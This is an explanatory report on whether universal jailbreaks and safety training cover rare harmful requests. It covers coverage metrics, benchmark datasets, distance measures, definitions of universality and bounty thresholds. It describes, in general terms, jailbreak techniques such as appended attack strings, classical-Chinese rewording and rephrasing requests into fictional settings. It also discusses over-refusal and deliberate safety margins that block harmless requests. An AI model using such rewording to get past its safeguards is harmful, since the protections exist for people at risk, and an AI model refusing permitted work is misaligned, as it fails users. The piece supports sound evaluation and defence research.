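# Coverage of rare and unusual harmful requests by universal adversarial attacks and safety training

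## What are rare harmful requests, universal attacks and coverage?

A universal adversarial attack is a single prompt, template or string of characters that makes a language model comply with many different harmful requests. Safety training is the part of a model's development that teaches it to refuse such requests or answer them safely. Attacks are tested on a limited list of harmful requests, and safety training uses a longer but still limited list. The requests people might actually make are far more varied than either list, and many of them are individually rare. Coverage is how much of this wider range an attack or safety training works on, and the measured amount depends a good deal on how one counts.

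### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

A chat model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that much of this writing comes from the internet and includes objectionable material. The raw model can therefore produce such material too, so developers fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. In other schemes, people or other models rate alternative answers, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it refuses the harmful requests in the examples, rather than adding a rule for each forbidden topic. The developer relies on the model to refuse similar requests as well.

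Many companies add a safety filter, a separate classifier that screens the user's prompts, the model's answers or the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters trained on artificial data, which the company generated from written rules about what its model Claude may help with. The filters cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. A later version runs a lightweight check on the activations for all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Such filters also learn from a sample, so they add another chance to block a harmful request but don't solve the basic problem of coverage.

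OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise treats the model's own alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as distinct layers. Test results do not always cover the same layers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that, for its safety index, the company tests commercial models through the developers' own services but runs models with downloadable weights locally, without any filter. This fairly represents what a determined user would encounter in each case, but it also means that a low score for a downloadable model reflects only its safety training.

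Every safeguard risks over-refusal, which means blocking harmless requests. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so developers choose a balance between safety and usefulness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" around the company's cybersecurity filters, which block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

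A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and researchers use "attack" to mean much the same thing. Some attacks are made for a single request. The attacker can reword that request, invent a story around it or search for a string that works with it, but the result may not work for any other request. Zou and colleagues instead looked for one string that an attacker can append to any harmful request without changing the request itself. An attack is universal if it can be reused in this way, unchanged, across requests. Sources differ on how many requests it must succeed on.

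Narrow jailbreaks, at the other end, unblock only one or a few specific behaviours. Anthropic ranks the reported jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model lower still, because it judged that they reached only the safety margin and none of the core harms behind it. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

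### Intent and wording

In a harmful request, the intent (the harmful thing the user wants) can vary independently of the way the user asks for it. Test designers increasingly separate the two. *MMJailBench* (2026) fixes 272 harmful intents and varies the framing around each one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, classifies the hazard and the attack separately because one attack can target every hazard and many attacks can target one hazard.

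Either part can be unlike what the model or its filter met in training. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures in a filter that the security company Sangfor runs for business customers. Some users disguised familiar harms, for instance by rewriting requests in classical Chinese. Others asked in ordinary words for things missing from the filter's training data, such as help with gambling. The table uses a request for a scam email as the familiar harm and gambling as the unfamiliar one. The bottom right cell combines both failures.

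| | Familiar content | Unfamiliar content |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar form** | A plain request for a scam email | A plain request for help with running illegal bets, where the training data contained nothing about gambling |
| **Unfamiliar form** | The scam email request in classical Chinese | The betting request in classical Chinese |

Familiarity depends on the particular training set. After Sangfor retrained its filter on gambling requests, the example in the top right cell belonged in the top left cell.

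The distinction matters because a safeguard can react to a request's wording rather than to the harm it asks for. Maple and colleagues tested eight models on the same requests with and without attacks, and three of them gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. The paper's other possible explanations are that the automatic judge was faulty and that the models failed to understand the disguised requests. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would look strong against unusual wording, but that result would be little evidence of how it handles an unusual harm requested in plain wording.

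The wording of a request does not always reveal the user's intent, either. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing a holiday show, writing a school project or building explosives. A survey in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) included a request from a person who wants a list of common scam techniques to check whether their parents have fallen for one, but a fraudster could send the same message. For such requests, someone has to decide what counts as a harmful answer before anybody can measure how often a model gives one.

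### Three senses of "rare"

People who worry about the long tail, meaning the many harmful intents that are each uncommon, can have different things in mind.

A request can be rare in real use, meaning that few users ever send it. It can also be rare in the datasets that researchers use for testing. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, contains 12 about terrorist content by the count in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), so an attack could fail on all 12 and still succeed on almost 98% of the list. Finally, a request can be far in meaning from even the most similar training examples. Ming and colleagues measure this by averaging a message's distance from its ten nearest training examples.

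A request can be rare in one sense but not in another. The gambling requests in Sangfor's case appeared in a bank's live traffic but were absent from training. Presumably, hardly any users ask about biological weapons, but AISI describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended domains, and developers have trained their models and filters on it accordingly. A harm can also be scarce in a dataset but similar to others that are common there. For example, a dataset might contain only one request about forging a concert ticket but many about other forgeries. A claim that an attack fails on rare requests therefore needs to specify which sense of "rare" it uses. Distance from the training data bears most directly on whether a safeguard generalises, while frequency in use affects how often a failure will occur.

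### Coverage as a weighted average

Coverage is the share of a stated set of harmful intents on which an attack or a defence works, with stated weights. Write q for an intent, a for an attack, s(a,q) for the attack's success on that intent (between 0 and 1) and w(q) for the weight the intent receives, with all weights adding up to 1. Then

C(a) = Σ w(q) · s(a,q),

where the sum runs over every intent in the set. For a defence, s is instead the share of cases in which the defence holds. If each tested request gets the same weight, C(a) is the attack success rate, or ASR, the usual headline figure in research papers.

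Both parts of the formula are less precise than they look. Measuring success requires a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful, and a standard for the judge to apply. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes standards ranging from mere non-refusal, even if the answer is wrong, to a correct and complete answer that someone could act on. Whether a model that responds with confident nonsense counts as broken or safe therefore depends on the standard.

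The number of attempts also matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break within one attempt. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, this was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. If ten attempts at 5.7% were independent, at least one would succeed about 44% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but s after one attempt is clearly a different quantity from s after ten.

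The weights can do even more to the result. Suppose a test set has three categories:

| Category | Requests | Attack succeeds on | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90% | 81 |
| B | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 0% | 0 |

Averaged over requests, coverage is 85.5%. Averaged over categories, it is (90 + 50 + 0) / 3, or 46.7%. Both calculations use the same attack, model and answers. The first average mostly reflects category A, which contains nine tenths of the requests, while the second gives a third of the weight to a single request.

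Weighting requests by severity gives another figure. If the request in category C would do a hundred times the damage of any other, coverage falls to 85.5 / 199, or about 43%. Had the attack succeeded on that request, severity-weighted coverage would have been 93.2%, while the average over requests would have risen by only one percentage point.

None of these averages is correct in general. Averaging over requests estimates how often the attack works in practice only if the test set reflects what people really ask, and a list that researchers wrote by hand may not. Weighting categories equally keeps small categories from disappearing, but the result depends on how the categories are drawn. Splitting category A into two halves raises the average over categories from 46.7% to 57.5%, although the attack has not changed. Maple and colleagues avoid a gap between the two averages by choosing 24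 requests for each of 11 hazards. This fixes the weighting in advance, so defamation counts as much as indiscriminate weapons in their overall result, a rise in unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack.

Severity weights come closest to what most people care about, but they are the hardest to agree on. A harm's category does not determine its severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) notes that, with AI agents, a privacy harm can be a draft that the user can still delete or a disclosure that nobody can take back. Industry has begun to work on common ratings for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports on a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, that also considers an attack's scope and how easy it is to deploy.

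The choice of test material also sets weights implicitly. Artificial Analysis currently limits its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, manipulation and data privacy, in effect giving them a weight of zero. The mix of requests within a category can also affect the score, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows. The Beam model refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests but only 83.4% of harmful requests with an ambiguous or well-meaning framing, for a combined figure of 88.9%. A test set with fewer ambiguous requests would have given the same model a higher figure.

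### What an attacker needs and what a defender needs

An attacker with a particular plan puts all the weight on the requests that the plan requires and none on the rest. In the example above, the attack works 90% of the time for an attacker who needs only requests in category A and fails for one who needs the request in category C, so the published average describes neither attacker's success rate.

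An attacker with a narrow aim may still need an attack that works on several requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies defines universal jailbreaks by their use in harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model, rather than a single toxic reply. If a plan needs five separate answers and an attack has an independent 90% chance of getting each one, it gets all five 59% of the time. With a 50% chance for each, it gets all five 3% of the time. Anthropic also writes in its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that when causing harm takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all.

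The defender has to protect every intent that matters against all available attacks at once. Twenty narrow jailbreaks that each work on a different 5% of the intents would together leave no intent protected, although none of them is close to universal. How exposed an intent is depends on the best attack anyone has for it, so measuring coverage one attack at a time will underestimate the overall exposure.

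The asymmetry also partly favours the defender, because a refusal at one indispensable step can stop a whole plan if the attacker cannot get that step from a textbook, an expert or another model. This is roughly why Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity. But under its draft scale, assessors can raise a rating when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

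## Which harmful requests do the standard datasets contain, and which do they miss?

Most published attack success rates are measured on a few public lists of harmful requests. The oldest still in common use is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023 with their universal attack. Researchers have since built several others, partly to fix AdvBench's faults, though they often borrowed from it.

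### Six test sets and their origins

AdvBench has 520 harmful requests and no categories. People wrote some of its text, and Vicuna, an early open chat model, wrote the rest, according to *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024). *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) points out that every request is a command. Real users also ask questions, and models sometimes refuse a request in one form and answer it in the other.

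To build *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of them then wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. Of the 510 requests, 200 are ordinary text, 100 ask for copyrighted material, 100 come with a passage of background information and 110 come with an image. For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) took 18 of the 100 requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and wrote the other 55 themselves. They also paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic to test for over-refusal.

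Xie and colleagues put ten requests in each of 44 categories. Li and colleagues aimed for a large dataset, collecting questions from earlier benchmarks and generating more with a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned on about 500 harmful questions and answers. The industry consortium MLCommons commissioned three outside suppliers to write the prompts for *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Half the prompts represent a user who asks directly, and half represent one who knows a little about safeguards and might, for example, claim to be a safety researcher.

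| Test set | Year of paper | Harmful requests | Categories | Requests per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | None | – |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 510 | 7 | 73 on average |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 | 10 | 10 on average |
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 440 | 44 | 10 |
| SALAD-Bench | 2024 | About 21,000 | 66 | At least 200 |
| AILuminate 1.0 | 2025 | 24,000 | 12 | 2,000 |

Researchers still used at least five of the six datasets in 2026. Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) used all of AdvBench in *Safety Paradox*. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 320 HarmBench requests in *DANGERLENS*, while *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports results on 400 requests from HarmBench and 79 from JailbreakBench. Two HarmBench scores can therefore cover different mixtures of harmful requests. Maple and colleagues used AILuminate 1.4 as their baseline.

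A study's conclusions can depend on which dataset it uses. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on SORRY-Bench and three other prompt sets. They found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety depended on the benchmark and the judge.

One problem with the older datasets is that their plain requests have become too easy. Li and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that models already handled older harmful questions safely about 99% of the time. When Hoang and colleagues sent AdvBench's requests to six models without any attack, the highest success rate was 0.6%. Researchers can still use AdvBench to compare attacks, but its requests alone no longer distinguish a well-trained model from an average one.

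Developers have also had years to train on these prompts or close copies, so a low score may reflect familiarity with the list. *FUSE* (2026) notes that a study cannot itself measure that exposure. Ghosh and colleagues address this by keeping half of AILuminate's prompts confidential and holding further prompts in reserve. Old lists also reflect what their authors worried about at the time. Even AILuminate 1.0 tests only single exchanges with a general-purpose chatbot, so it misses harm that builds up over a long conversation.

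Several of these datasets borrow from earlier ones, so an attack that does well on three of them has not passed three independent tests. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's 200 ordinary requests on AdvBench and the competition data, JailbreakBench took requests from both, and SALAD-Bench and SORRY-Bench drew on a wider set of earlier datasets, including AdvBench. The overlap is mostly in subject matter, since Xie and colleagues found only 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests word for word in the datasets they drew on.

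### What is inside AdvBench

Hoang and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort AdvBench's 520 requests into seven categories. It put 296 under illegal activity, 97 under hate speech, 44 under malware, 44 under fraud, 16 under physical harm, 15 under economic harm and 8 under privacy violation.

An attack that worked on every request about illegal activity or hate speech, and on nothing else, would fail completely in five of the seven categories. Its overall success rate would still be 76% (393 of 520), which most readers would take as evidence of a broad attack. The imbalance can also hide improvements. If a model answered all eight privacy requests and its developer fixed this, the overall rate would fall by only 1.5 percentage points, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

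These labels deserve some suspicion. Fraud, malware and many privacy violations are also illegal, so the size of the largest category partly depends on how the model chose among overlapping labels. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) lists 24 AdvBench requests that contain the word "bomb", but the model labelled only 16 requests as physical harm, so at least eight of the bomb requests must be in other categories. Models can also make mistakes with simpler labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, and they agreed with it on 78% of the 100 prompts they read themselves.

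Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are also near-duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured how similar each request was to every other request in the same dataset. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another request. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at that threshold compared with 3.5% in its own comparison sample.

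Golchin and Wetter work for a company that sells data services, which gives them some interest in finding fault with free datasets. Their thresholds are also arbitrary, and short commands that begin the same way will look alike whatever their content. But Mazeika and colleagues had earlier counted just 58 unique behaviours among AdvBench's 520 requests, which is also 11%. The exact match is probably luck, because the similarity figure depends heavily on the threshold, but both results suggest that AdvBench has far fewer distinct harmful intents than requests.

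Duplicate requests give some intents hidden extra weight in the success rate. If twenty requests ask in slightly different words how to break into a government database, that intent counts twenty times, and an attack that works on one version will probably work on most of the others. A dataset with duplicates also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. *FUSE* reports that its 200 test queries amounted to 162 effectively unique ones. All the duplicates came from one source, whose 66 queries formed only 28 groups.

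Safety training datasets can have the same fault. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner said that most of the harmful prompts in BeaverTails, a large public collection of prompts and answers, restate the same few actions. A model trained on many examples may therefore learn to refuse relatively few kinds of harmful request. It is hard to know how far this applies to the leading commercial models, because their developers generally don't publish their safety training data.

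AdvBench is an extreme case of an imbalance common across the field. Xie and colleagues sorted ten earlier datasets into their 44 categories and found many requests about fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes. Self-harm had less than a third as many requests as fraud, and crimes involving animals and leaks of personal information were also scarce. To correct this, they wrote new requests until every category had ten. But ten requests cannot represent everything a category covers, and a score based on so few is rough.

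### How categories are made, and why they disagree

Balancing a dataset by category only helps if the categories are sensible, and there is no agreed way to choose them. Chao and colleagues took theirs from OpenAI's usage policies. An MLCommons working group that anyone could join chose AILuminate's twelve hazards by consensus. *MCBench* (2026) used a language model to propose subcategories, boundaries and difficult edge cases, and includes the prompt. A model trained on the existing safety literature will probably propose mostly categories already in it.

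Xie and colleagues used the most systematic procedure of the six. They merged the categories of ten earlier benchmarks and split the vague ones, then used GPT-4 to sort the old requests into the new categories. Four authors read each request that didn't fit and decided whether to add or divide a category. They repeated this process until all four agreed that no more changes were needed. The final categories should cover the harms in the earlier datasets, but reviewing the requests that didn't fit could not reveal a harm that all ten had missed.

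Some disagreements between the datasets come from how finely they divide harmful requests. AILuminate has a single category for nonviolent crimes, which includes fraud, drug offences, arson, illegal gun-making, hacking and labour trafficking, and this category has only as many prompts as defamation. A model that was weak only on labour trafficking could still score well on nonviolent crimes. SORRY-Bench divides the same crimes into much narrower categories.

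Other schemes group harms differently. HarmBench puts drugs with chemical and biological weapons, presumably because both involve chemistry, while AILuminate puts drug offences with other nonviolent crimes. *DailySafe* (2026) classifies its test cases by what the user is doing, such as storing food or caring for a relative, and records the danger separately, so its 42 categories can't be matched to a list of harms.

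Countries and developers also differ over what is harmful. Xie and colleagues mention that hate speech can be a crime in Germany and is often constitutionally protected in the United States. They included legal advice as a category, although some developers allow their models to give it, and found that only one of more than 50 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, consistently refused such requests. The other models' low refusal rates probably reflect their developers' policies more than gaps in safety training. Because the benchmark's categories are fine-grained, users can leave this one out.

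Yang and colleagues tried to group the requests in many benchmarks into eight categories, based on how the harm happens or what it damages. This makes the benchmarks easier to compare, but none of the eight categories obviously covers HarmBench's 100 copyright requests or the unqualified medical advice that AILuminate counts as a hazard. Anyone converting between schemes has to force some requests into a category or drop them.

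Some harms are missed because the category definitions don't cover them. AILuminate's defamation rules prohibit damaging falsehoods about living people and allow them about people who died at least 25 years ago, but they don't cover someone who died ten years ago. Its hate category covers only sensitive personal characteristics, so it allows text that demeans people for their profession. When a harm fits several categories, Ghosh and colleagues sensibly ask annotators to decide only whether an answer breaks any policy, not which one. The overall score then doesn't depend on how the prompt was categorized, but each category's score still depends on which category the prompt's writer chose.

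The way researchers clean their data creates a larger gap. Mazeika and colleagues chose requests that most reasonable people would not want a public model to fulfil. Li and colleagues removed questions that a scoring model considered insufficiently harmful. They also had three language models label the questions from public datasets and kept only those on which all three agreed, which presumably discarded many requests that fall between categories. Vishnubhotla and colleagues kept only the clearly harmful prompts from one of their sources. These decisions make scoring more reliable, but together they remove requests whose harm depends on context or whose category is unclear, and unusual harmful requests are especially likely to have these features.

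### Comparison with real misuse

Public studies that directly compare these lists with logs of what people with harmful aims actually ask are hard to find. Among the builders of the six sets, Ghosh and colleagues came closest. They compared the lengths of AILuminate's prompts with those of messages from real users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. But most people there ask ordinary questions, and a match in length would be little evidence that the prompts cover the harms malicious users want. Fifteen volunteers also checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, or at most 750 prompts across four languages. Volunteers can judge whether a prompt sounds plausible, but not how often people send it.

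Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write requests like those in AdvBench, where phrases such as "without getting caught" recur constantly. This is plausible for anyone trying to avoid detection. But they rely on general accounts of how attackers behave rather than a sample of real attempts, and some users with harmful aims may well be careless or blunt.

*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes two datasets from real use. ToxicChat has 10,166 labelled samples from users' conversations with Vicuna, and the other dataset has 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites. Both are useful, but neither can supply the weights for a coverage estimate. People who chatted with an early research model are an unusual sample, and some were surely just testing it. The jailbreak collection mainly shows how people try to get past safeguards rather than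 what they want once they have.

Developers have better records, but their published reports cover only the misuse they noticed and chose to disclose. These reports can show that a harm occurs, but not how common it is. Records of live traffic matter because they can include requests that developers didn't anticipate. Ming and colleagues, for example, found gambling requests in a bank's live traffic, although the filter's builders had not thought to include gambling. A practitioner quoted in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* doubted that any dataset could be representative, because misuse is "kind of a moving target".

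Real requests are probably also more specific than those in the lists. Mazeika and colleagues contrast a general request for instructions to make cocaine, which a search engine could largely satisfy, with a request to compare several given methods and pick the easiest one to carry out undetected at home. An answer to the second would give the user more than a search would. HarmBench's 100 requests with background information are of this second kind, but most entries in the standard lists are general one-line requests. Any particular combination of circumstances is rare, so the rare requests in real misuse may mostly involve common harms with unusual details.

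### Measuring distance from a dataset

To say that a request is unlike the training data, one needs a measure of likeness. The usual one relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and smaller when they diverge. If e(q) is the vector for a new request q, its distance from a training set D is

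d(q) = 1 − max cos(e(q), e(x)), with the maximum taken over every x in D.

The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance between a request's embedding and that of the closest training example. Averaging over the ten nearest examples, as Ming and colleagues do, makes the result less sensitive to a single odd one. Comparing the texts directly, without an embedding model, needs less computation. *FUSE* splits each query into overlapping strings of eight characters, then divides the number of strings two queries share by the number that appear in either. This method detects near-copies well but misses almost all paraphrases.

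A second approach compares whole sets. If p is the share of each category in one set and r its share in another, then

TV = ½ Σ |p − r|

gives the proportion of requests that would have to change category for the two sets to match. On the labels from Hoang and colleagues, AdvBench is 47% away from an even spread over seven categories. Such a figure describes the bulk of a dataset and is nearly useless for the long tail. Adding one wholly unprecedented request to a thousand familiar ones changes it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

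Researchers can also separate test requests from training requests by leaving a category out of training and testing on it afterwards. The results are easy to interpret as long as the categories don't overlap. AdvBench's overlap, so removing all 16 physical harm requests would still leave at least eight requests mentioning bombs in the training data, and the model's later refusals of bomb requests would look like generalisation. HarmBench requires less separation. Mazeika and colleagues ask researchers not to tune attacks or defences on its 410 test requests or on requests with the same meaning, but they allow other requests from the same categories.

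Another option is to use the date a prompt was written. A model cannot have memorised the exact text of a prompt written after its training ended, but the prompt may still request a familiar harm, such as a scam email.

A request's distance from the training data is also easy to confuse with its difficulty. Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, tested several attacks on 100 requests that they describe as outside the distribution of their AdvBench-based training data. They suggest that this explains why success rates were lower than in the attacks' original papers. One of the attacks was the string search of Zou and colleagues, run separately for each request. Against Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 46% of AdvBench requests and only 5% of the new ones, as scored by the same judge. The search uses no training set when run this way, so its drop needs another explanation. The model may simply have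 refused the new requests more firmly.

The most serious weakness of text-based distance is that it confuses wording with intent. Suppose the training data contains the first request in the table below, and the other two are new. The last column gives the number of words each new request shares with the training request, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

| Request | Harm | Word overlap |
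|---|---|---|
| Write an email that tricks a customer into sending their bank password. | Phishing (in training) | – |
| Write an email that tricks a witness into missing their court date. | Obstructing justice | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Draft a fake security alert so people type in login details. | Phishing | 1/22 = 0.05 |

This measure rates the familiar harm as more novel than the new one. An embedding model would do better because it has learned that "login details" and "password" are related, but its similarity scores also depend on language, format and style. In a simplified example where subject and style each make up half of the similarity score, the witness request might score 0.3 on subject and 1.0 on style, for an overall score of 0.65. The phishing request for a fake security alert, translated into classical Chinese, might score 0.9 on subject and 0.1 on style. Its overall score would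 be 0.50, so it would again look more novel than the witness request.

Text embeddings can overstate or understate how varied a dataset's harmful requests are. SORRY-Bench includes 20 rewritten versions of each of its 440 requests, such as versions in slang, other languages and ciphers. An embedding model would score these 8,800 extra prompts as very diverse, although they add no harmful intent to the original 440. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that accept images, has the opposite problem. Some of its attacks use one fixed text and hide the harmful request in the picture, so the texts are almost 100% similar even when the requests differ.

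New wording is still worth testing because models react to it. When Golchin and Wetter reworded AdvBench's requests to remove the alarming phrases while trying to preserve the intent, the average success rate over ten models rose from about 4% to 88%. They also moved many requests into invented settings such as a game world, where an answer may not be as harmful. Such failures show that a safeguard depends on familiar wording, but they aren't evidence about harms missing from the training data, even if the reworded requests lie far from that data in embedding space.

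A partial remedy is to restate every request in the same plain style before measuring, much as Xie and colleagues rewrote all their basic requests as commands. More of the remaining distance then reflects the harm itself. But the rewriter must first work out the intent, which is hardest for the ambiguous and unusual requests that the measurement is supposed to find.

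## When does an attack count as universal?

An attack that works on 80% of a list of harmful requests counts as universal under some definitions but not others. The label has practical consequences because developers pay rewards for universal jailbreaks and announce whether anyone has found one. In June 2026, a dispute over how much one jailbreak mattered kept an Anthropic model offline for more than two weeks.

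### The definitions in use

In 2023, Zou and colleagues built an attack string on one group of requests and reported the share of held-out requests on which it also worked. They set no threshold for calling an attack universal, which makes universality a matter of degree.

Developers who run contests need a clear winner, so they use short, fixed lists of questions. When Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A later public challenge used eight. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that, in a clean chat, got answers to ten biological and chemical questions without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept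 the top reward and cut the list to five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward to $50,000.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They ran attacks on 72 requests in each domain.

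AISI calls an attack universal if it overrides safeguards across a range of harmful request categories, and doesn't say how many. But when it compared how long an expert needed to find a universal attack on each of two models, it considered only biological misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* is similarly loose, describing a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.

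| Source | Tested on | Needed to count as universal |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Held-out requests | No fixed mark |
| Anthropic's filter tests | 10 questions, later 8 | Detailed answers to all |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 10 biological and chemical questions | Answers to all from one prompt |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | 5 biological questions | Answers to all from one prompt |
| Timm and colleagues | 72 requests in each of 5 domains | 75% of one domain |
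| AISI | A range of categories | No number given |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others want to agree on a common definition of a universal attack as part of a shared way of rating jailbreaks.

### What the thresholds require

Suppose an attack succeeds on each request independently with probability p. It clears a list of n questions with probability pⁿ. Its chance of succeeding on at least 54 of FAR.AI's 72 requests, which is exactly 75%, is

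Σ C(72,k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁷²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 54 to k = 72,

where C(72,k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 72.

| Success on each request (p) | All 5 questions | All 8 | All 10 | At least 54 of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 2% | 0.6% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% | 11% | 88% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% | 60% | Over 99% |

An attack with an 80% success rate will probably fail any one of the contests but pass FAR.AI's test. Cutting a contest's list from ten questions to five triples the attack's chance of winning. Timm and colleagues give the threshold as "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another. The stricter version requires 55 successes, which lowers the 80% attack's chance of passing from 88% to 82%.

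Short lists are also noisier. A mediocre attack, with p at 60%, clears five questions 8% of the time but almost never reaches 54 out of 72. If twenty people in a contest each enter a different attack of this quality, the chance that at least one gets lucky and clears all five questions is about 80%, compared with 11% for a list of ten.

Timm and colleagues had a good reason to accept less than 100%. Their expert reviewers disagreed about whether some of the chemical and explosives requests were harmful, and a lower threshold stops a few doubtful requests from deciding the result. But it also allows large gaps in coverage. Half of each domain's requests are technical, and these are spread evenly over six topics. An attack could fail on all 18 technical requests in three of those topics and still count as universal if it worked on everything else.

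The judge also affects how strict a threshold is. Compared with human labels, FAR.AI's automatic judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly across answers, an attack that succeeded on 80% of requests would score about 62%, and an attack would have to succeed on about 98% to score 75%. The judges probably missed mostly borderline answers, so the real effect may be smaller, but FAR.AI's threshold is likely stricter than the stated figure.

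Retries, however, raise an attack's chance of clearing every question. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. If the 80% attack gets two tries at each question, its chance on each rises to 96%, and its chance of clearing all ten rises from 11% to 66%. With three tries, it is 92%. Retries only help when failures are due to chance. An attack that always works on 80% of requests and never on the other 20% gains nothing from them. OpenAI's announcements mention no limit on attempts. Someone with harmful aims may not be able to retry as freely. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days and monitors it for signs of attacks.

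None of these tests provides much evidence about requests outside its own domain. OpenAI's bounty uses a handful of biology questions, so neither a winning prompt nor the failure of every entrant is direct evidence about stalking or fraud. FAR.AI deliberately counts each domain separately. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the domains correspond to distinct groups of attackers, and someone writing ransomware presumably doesn't need the same prompt to work for explosives. Counting domains separately is sensible for threat assessment, but it allows an attack to be "universal" and fail in four of the five domains. Many of the universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found worked in only one.

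### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released one model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that redirected blocked requests to an older, weaker model.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), are also part of professional security testing. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find, and benign uses include ordinary debugging. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's filters to block the first two groups. The safety margin around those two groups covers much of the third and some of the fourth. Anthropic made this margin larger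 for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

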